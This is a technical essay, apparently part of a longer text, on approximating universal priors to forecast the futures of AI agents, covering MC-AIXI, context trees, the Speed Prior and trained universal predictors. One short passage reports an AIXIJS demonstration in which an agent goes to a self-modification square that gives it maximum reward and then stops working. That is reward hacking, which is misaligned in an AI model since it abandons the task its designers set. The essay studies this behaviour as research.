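The proofs could still provide some information about the future. Suppose the government fixes the plan to build the dam and replaces the reward with a score of 1 if Wikipedia reports a flood within ten years. The highest proven claim is then a lower bound on the mixture's probability of such a report. A second search, with a score of 1 for no report, gives an upper bound. If the two searches prove lower bounds of 0.05 and 0.8, the probability of a report is between 5 and 20 percent. Real bounds might be much looser, because a proof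 must account for the silent programs too. The method also covers only the outcomes people ask about, so it would not reveal the extinction of a fish nobody had thought of.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, published in 2002, still predicts percepts but penalizes programs for running time as well as length. In one version, a program's usual weight is divided by its number of computation steps, so a program that needs a million steps is penalized as if it were about 20 bits longer. A program that runs without producing output keeps losing weight, so after a certain time it can no longer change the forecast much.

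*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) shows that a variant of this prior predicts well when the data come from a process whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. Computing the variant may take doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2^(2^n) for n bits of data.

The penalty also changes which programs produce the samples. A simulated universe in which manipulators evolve over 10^100 steps would lose 332 bits, far more than the manipulators' 10-bit lead in the earlier comparison, but a program that simulates our own universe from its beginning would lose a similar amount. Most samples would then probably come from quick statistical rules about what the sensors receive. Such rules can be accurate in familiar situations, but they may be of little use for predicting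 the effects of a plan that nobody has tried.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no formal rule for learning from experience can both be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern. He wanted such a rule to meet both requirements, and he was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize learning from experience. The proof applies to AIXItl, the Speed Prior and everything else a computer can run.

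We can defeat a given predictor by building a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, the predictor computes the probability that the next bit is a 1. If that probability is one half or more, we write a 0, and otherwise we write a 1. We then give the predictor the new bit and repeat.

One computable predictor estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of ones so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). We can construct a sequence it predicts badly by always choosing the bit it considers less likely, or 0 if the two are tied. Its first four estimates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, so the sequence starts 0, 1, 0, 1, and it alternates forever. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so its squared error is at least 1/4 at every step, or at least 2,500 in total after 10,000 steps. If a 50-bit program generates this sequence, the universal mixture's total squared error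 is at most about 17.

A better predictor would detect the alternation, but a different sequence would defeat it. That sequence is always computable, because a program for it needs only the predictor's code and a few extra lines. The universal prior avoids this only because no program can compute its predictions. As Sterkenburg points out, the problem remains if we allow limit-computable predictors and ask for one that matches all of them, because the same construction works with a halting oracle.

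A variant of the argument shows why no program can approximate the universal prior's predictions from below. If one could, another program could use it to print 1s until it confirmed that the predictor gave another 1 a probability above one half, then print a 0, and repeat. The predictor would then give a probability below one half to infinitely many 0s in a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

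Nature may never produce such a sequence, but a person with a copy of the predictor can produce one deliberately. If a company knew which program the government used to forecast pollution in a river, it could discharge waste on exactly the days when the program considered a discharge less likely than not. The company would need about as much computing power as the government, but no deep understanding of the program.

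### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of the universal prior cannot give both of their standard replies to critics. To the objection that the forecasts depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, they reply that forecasts from different machines converge as data accumulate. When critics point out that nobody can compute the prior, they reply that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that these replies conflict because the approximations need not converge.

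The convergence reply relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose two probability distributions assign probability zero to the same events. Then, with probability one under either distribution, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as both are updated on more of the same data. The priors of different universal machines meet this condition because they differ by at most a constant factor.

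Two computable approximations may disagree about which events have probability zero. Each gives probability zero to an infinite sequence built to defeat it, but the other may give that sequence a positive probability. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that at least one of the two then gives positive probability to polarization, in which they move towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

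For example, suppose Ann is certain that a fair coin produces the bits, while Bob thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that and a 50 percent chance that every bit is zero. After 20 zeros, Bob is 99.9999 percent sure that the zeros will never end, while Ann still gives that a probability of zero. Further zeros make Bob more confident but don't change Ann's estimate.

Neth claims only that two approximations could behave like this, not that every pair will. The two might come from different machines, or from the same machine with different rules for cutting off the search. One could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but then all of them would rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

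If computable approximations replace the exact priors, forecasts from futures sampled on two different machines may never agree, even for the actions the agent takes. The exact priors guarantee that the forecasts for those actions converge.

A referee objected that someone can adopt the exact prior and use approximations only to calculate its values. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a person or a machine can have a prior that no physical process could compute. In practice, a person who stops a search through programs also has no limit on the error comparable to the one an engineer has when using 3.1416 for π, where the error is known to be below 0.00001.

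Solomonoff called his prior a kind of "gold standard" for prediction, something to aim for even if nobody can reach it. Sterkenburg finds this advice almost empty, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and limits. One can define the machine so that the predictor is the only program it runs within those limits. He proposes instead to accept that every usable method makes assumptions, and to find out which situations they suit. Neth adds that Bayesians who already regard a prior as a personal judgement have nothing new to worry about. That seems right, but these Bayesians can't then present sampled futures as the predictions of a universal standard.

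### Smaller classes of environments

The impossibility results apply to predictors that must handle every computable environment. In the easiest restricted case, the predictor is given a single computable model that never stops. Leike and Hutter prove that a computer can then find an action whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, provided the discounting of later rewards is also computable. The computer can also sample futures by running the model.

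One can also mix the predictions of many programs and require each program to return its next prediction within a million computation steps. No program can then run forever without predicting, so a computer can calculate the mixture to any desired accuracy. Sterkenburg gives a guarantee for such mixtures that assumes nothing about how the data arise. If a program has weight w, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the program gives it. For a mixture of a million equally weighted programs, the total log loss over the whole sequence is therefore at most 20 bits higher than that of the best program. Putnam's construction still produces a sequence on which the mixture fails, but every program in the mixture fails on that sequence as well.

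This guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes. For the choice of actions, Leike reports a positive result by Hutter about environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always return to any state it has left. An agent with a mixture over such environments learns to act optimally if it looks further ahead as time goes on. If it doesn't, a dogmatic prior can still trap it. The result depends on the agent being able to start exploring afresh at any time, whatever it has done before, so it does not cover a valley in which a species of fish can die out.

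## Programs that have sampled futures

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes MC-AIXI, an agent built around a mixture small enough for a computer to calculate exactly. MC-AIXI uses prediction trees in place of AIXI's programs and samples a limited number of futures instead of summing over all of them. It learned several simple games without being told the rules.

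### A mixture over prediction trees

MC-AIXI writes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept one bit at a time. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how many of the most recent bits each prediction depends on. In an example from Veness and colleagues, if the last bit was a 1, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1. If the last bit was a 0, the probability is 0.3 when the bit before it was a 1 and 0.5 when that bit was a 0.

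The agent estimates these probabilities from its history. If a zeros and b ones have followed a context, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 in that context is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). A context that has never occurred therefore gets a probability of one half.

Context tree weighting, a method from 1995, averages the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth. A tree whose shape takes n bits to describe has a prior weight of 2^-n, so small trees start with more weight, as short programs do in the universal prior.

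With a maximum depth of 1 there are two trees, each with a starting weight of one half. One ignores the history and the other checks the last bit. Suppose the string starts with a 1, which serves only as context, and continues 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The tree that ignores the history gives these six bits a probability of 5/1,024. The tree that checks the last bit gives them 25/256, because a 0 follows every 1 and a 1 follows every 0, so it now has 20 times the weight of the other tree. It gives a probability of 7/8 that the next bit is a 0, and the other tree gives 1/2, so the mixture's forecast is 20/21 × 7/8 + 1/21 × 1/2 = 6/7.

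There are 26 trees at depth 3, 458,330 at depth 5 and about 10^181 at depth 10. MC-AIXI used a depth of 96 for most of its games. It can do this because the trees share branches. The agent keeps one full tree with counts at every node, and calculates a value for each node above the maximum depth:

P(node) = ½ × (probability of the bits seen there, from the node's own counts) + ½ × P(left child) × P(right child).

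At the maximum depth, a node's value depends only on its own counts. The value at the top is the mixture's probability for the whole string, which in the example is ½ × 5/1,024 + ½ × 5/16 × 5/16. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from top to bottom, so a tree of depth 96 needs 97 updates per bit.

The string also includes the agent's actions. The trees can condition on these actions but don't predict them, so, as in AIXI's mixture, an action is never evidence about the world.

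### Searching through sampled futures

MC-AIXI samples a percept one bit at a time and updates the counts after each bit, as if it had received that bit from the environment. The later parts of a sampled future are therefore consistent with the earlier ones. After sampling each future, the agent undoes these updates.

It chooses an action as follows:

1. Starting from the current history, it picks an action, samples a percept, and repeats. It favours actions that have led to high rewards in earlier samples, with a bonus for actions it has rarely sampled.
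2. When it reaches a history that it hasn't sampled before, it stores that history and picks the remaining actions at random until it reaches the horizon.
3. It adds up the rewards and updates the average reward of every stored action along the way.
4. When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average.

With enough samples, the averages converge to the values that a complete look-ahead would give.

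These samples don't show what the agent will do, because many of the actions in them are random or bad moves that the search is trying out. Forecasting its behaviour would require a full search at each step of a sampled future. On a small grid one search took 0.3 seconds, so a hundred forecasts of ten steps each would take about five minutes.

In preliminary tests, Veness and colleagues also trained a predictor on the actions the search chose, and used it to replace the random actions. This improved the agent's performance in a maze and presumably made the sampled futures more like the agent's real behaviour. Self-AIXI is based on a similar idea.

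### What the agent learned

The table lists the resources MC-AIXI used when it came close to the best possible score. The last column is for a simpler planner that compares only the first actions and picks all later ones at random.

| Game | Steps of experience | Sampled futures per action | Seconds per action | Average reward per step | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
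| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Tiger, starting on a chair | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

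In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors whenever the opponent's move is random, because after losing to rock, the agent is certain to win the next round with paper. This earns 0.25 per round on average. To reach that score, MC-AIXI had to learn how its own move affects what the opponent does next.

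In the tiger game, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other gains 10. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives a report of where the gold is that is correct 85 percent of the time. After one report, opening the door it indicates loses 6.5 points on average. If two reports agree, the tiger is behind the door they indicate 3 percent of the time, and opening it gains about 6.7 points on average. The decision depends on an outcome that occurs in about one future in 33, which may be why the agent needed so many samples.

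All these scores measure reward, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the sampled futures. The simpler planner came within 0.03 of MC-AIXI on six of the eight games, although its sampled futures consisted mostly of random play. A planner can often rank first actions correctly even when its forecasts of what comes later are quite poor.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent never sees the whole maze. At each step it receives 16 bits about nearby walls, visible ghosts and food, the smell of food, and whether a power pill is active. The agent's reward increased with experience (up to 250,000 steps) and with the number of futures sampled per action (from 500 to 5,000). It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved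 erratically in long, empty corridors.

### What the trees cannot express

Each step of Pac-Man takes up 26 bits of the history, including the action and the reward, so a depth of 96 covers fewer than four steps. An agent that has walked down an empty corridor for longer than that can't tell from its recent history where it came from. This may explain the erratic behaviour.

A tree can't represent a rule that depends on anything further back than its depth. Suppose a type of dam always fails exactly ten years after construction, and recent percepts don't reveal how old each dam is. The trees can learn how often such dams fail, but the failures in sampled futures would be scattered over all the years.

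The trees also don't generalise well. If a tree checks an irrelevant bit, it has to learn everything twice, once for each value of that bit. Veness and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

A deep enough mixture predicts well if the next percept depends only on a limited number of recent steps, by a rule that never changes. Its total squared error grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps, so its average error per step goes to zero. As with AIXI, this guarantee covers only predictions of what follows the actions the agent actually takes.

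For example, suppose actions and percepts are single bits, and the agent has pressed L many times and always received a 1. The tree that ignores the history gives a probability near 1 to another 1 after R. Every other tree checks the action first, has no data for R, and gives a probability of one half. The tree that ignores the history has half of the prior weight, and both kinds of tree give the history the same probability, so the forecast of a 1 after R approaches 3/4 as the agent keeps pressing L.

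Veness and colleagues avoided this problem by making the agent act at random for much of its training. In the cheese maze, 99.9 percent of its actions were random at first, about 61 percent after 5,000 steps, and 8 percent after 25,000.

### Hypotheses that people can read

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses the same kind of search with a mixture over maps. The agent explores a grid to find a dispenser that sometimes gives a large reward. Listing every 6 × 6 map with just two kinds of tile would take 2^36 hypotheses, about 70 billion. One of the paper's mixtures therefore contains only maps that differ in the dispenser's location, which gives 100 hypotheses for a 10 × 10 grid.

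People can read this agent's beliefs directly. The demonstration program in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) colours each square by the probability the agent assigns to the dispenser being there. A programmer decided in advance what the world could contain, so Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knows what the parts of a hypothesis represent doesn't apply.

In one demonstration, the grid has a square where the agent can modify itself so that all its percepts give the maximum reward. The agent, which looks six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser as usual until the square was within six steps, then went straight to it. After that, every action gave the maximum reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful. Six-step futures sampled at the start would not have shown this, because the square was still too far away.

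### Continuations that include the agent's actions

Two earlier designs used much larger classes of hypotheses. Veness and colleagues mention one by Pankov (2008) that samples programs according to their probability under the universal prior. Any such method needs to find programs that fit a long history much faster than it could by choosing their bits with coin flips.

Di Franco (2010), in *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, replaced programs with recurrent neural networks, which keep an internal state from one step to the next. In theory such networks can imitate any program, and they return an output at every step, so the agent never has to wait for an output that may never come. The agent keeps a sample of networks, initially gives more weight to those whose parameters take fewer bits to describe, and reweights them by how well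 they predict.

Each network predicts the agent's next action and next percept. To plan, the agent samples continuations of actions and percepts and groups them by their first action. It then takes the action whose continuations have the highest average reward.

This treats the agent's own actions as evidence about the world. If the networks had learned from the expert who could see the hidden coin, the agent would expect to win whatever it pressed.

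The design also produces the fewest samples for the actions the networks rate least likely, which may be the ones people most want to know about. If the networks assign a 1 percent probability to the agent pressing R, about 5 of 500 continuations start with R.

Di Franco suggested a sample of 2^n networks for n parameters, which is about a million for 20 parameters and 10^30 for 100. The paper describes the algorithm and leaves experimental results to a planned second part.

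The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* predicts its total reward instead of its percepts, and rounds that reward down to one of a fixed number of levels. With ten levels, plans that lead to rewards of 0.31 and 0.39 have the same predicted outcome, 0.3.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained single networks to imitate an entire mixture of programs. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. A network isn't told which program produced a sequence, so to minimise its average loss it has to weigh all the programs that could have produced the symbols so far, as the mixture does.

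The programs were written in a language with seven instructions. Each ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five kinds of network, including Transformers, the type behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older recurrent type.

Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss, so they compared the networks' loss with an upper limit on it. If a 30-bit program prints a sequence, the universal prior gives that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−30), so the ideal predictor's total loss is at most 30 bits. For each test sequence, they set the limit to the length of the program that had generated it, after removing useless instructions. All the networks had a lower average loss than this limit. That is an achievement, because the networks never saw the programs, but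 it doesn't show that they were close to the ideal. Many other programs may print the same sequence, so the ideal predictor's loss could be much lower than the limit.

A stricter test used sequences generated by random prediction trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. After training on such sequences, the largest Transformer matched context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. Transformers trained on random programs did slightly better than chance on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

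The networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and the Transformers' predictions became much worse on test sequences of up to 1,024. The LSTMs handled the longer sequences best on the tree data. Like the Wikipedia compressors, the networks always received the correct preceding symbols in these tests and never continued from their own predictions.

These networks take no actions. They could continue a history of the valley, but they have no separate input for a plan to build a dam.

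### How small errors add up

If a model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, only 37 percent of its 100-step futures are error-free, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. For 95 percent to be error-free, the model would have to predict each step correctly 99.95 percent of the time. In Pac-Man, each percept consists of 24 bits, so a four-step future has 96 bits. At 99 percent accuracy per bit, about 38 percent of these futures would be error-free.

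Errors in a sampled future usually aren't independent, because each sampled percept becomes part of the history the model uses to predict the next one. Suppose the true sequence alternates between 0 and 1, and the model continues the alternation correctly 99 percent of the time. After one mistake, every following bit is wrong until the model makes another mistake. The hundredth bit is then correct in only 57 percent of samples, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the true bits didn't depend on each other, the hundredth would still be correct in 99 percent of samples.

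How quickly a forecast gets worse depends heavily on what it predicts. If a sampled future has too much rain on one day, the river may be back to normal a week later. If it wrongly shows the dam breaking, everything after that is wrong too.

In a world with real randomness, events should occur in the samples with the right frequencies, but a sampled future doesn't have to match what actually happens. One can measure a trained model's shortfall by how many more bits of loss it has than the exact mixture, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture. By Pinsker's inequality, a total shortfall of 0.01 bits can change the probability of any event by at most 6 percentage points. The shortfall adds up over steps, so 0.01 bits at each of 100 steps makes a total of 1 bit, which raises the limit to 59 points.

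This limit applies to futures sampled from the beginning. Li and Teng prove by construction that forecasts can be much worse after a history to which the mixture gives a low probability. Suppose some environment always produces an opening sequence to which the mixture gives a probability of about one in a million (2^(−20)). A predictor could then replace its next 10,485 forecasts in that environment with coin flips, and its total shortfall would still be at most 0.01 bits, because so few of the mixture's sequences begin this way.

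The extra squared error, averaged over all environments by their prior weights, is at most 0.69 times the shortfall. A model can therefore do very well on average and still be useless in a rare situation. The proof gives no reason to think that trained networks usually fail this way, but a low average loss doesn't rule it out.

Li and Teng suggest training more on rare but important situations. If designers devote a tenth of the training data to dams, the guarantee for dams depends on that tenth rather than on how rare dams were in the original data. But the guarantee is still an average over the dams in the training data, so it provides little assurance about a plan for a new kind of dam.
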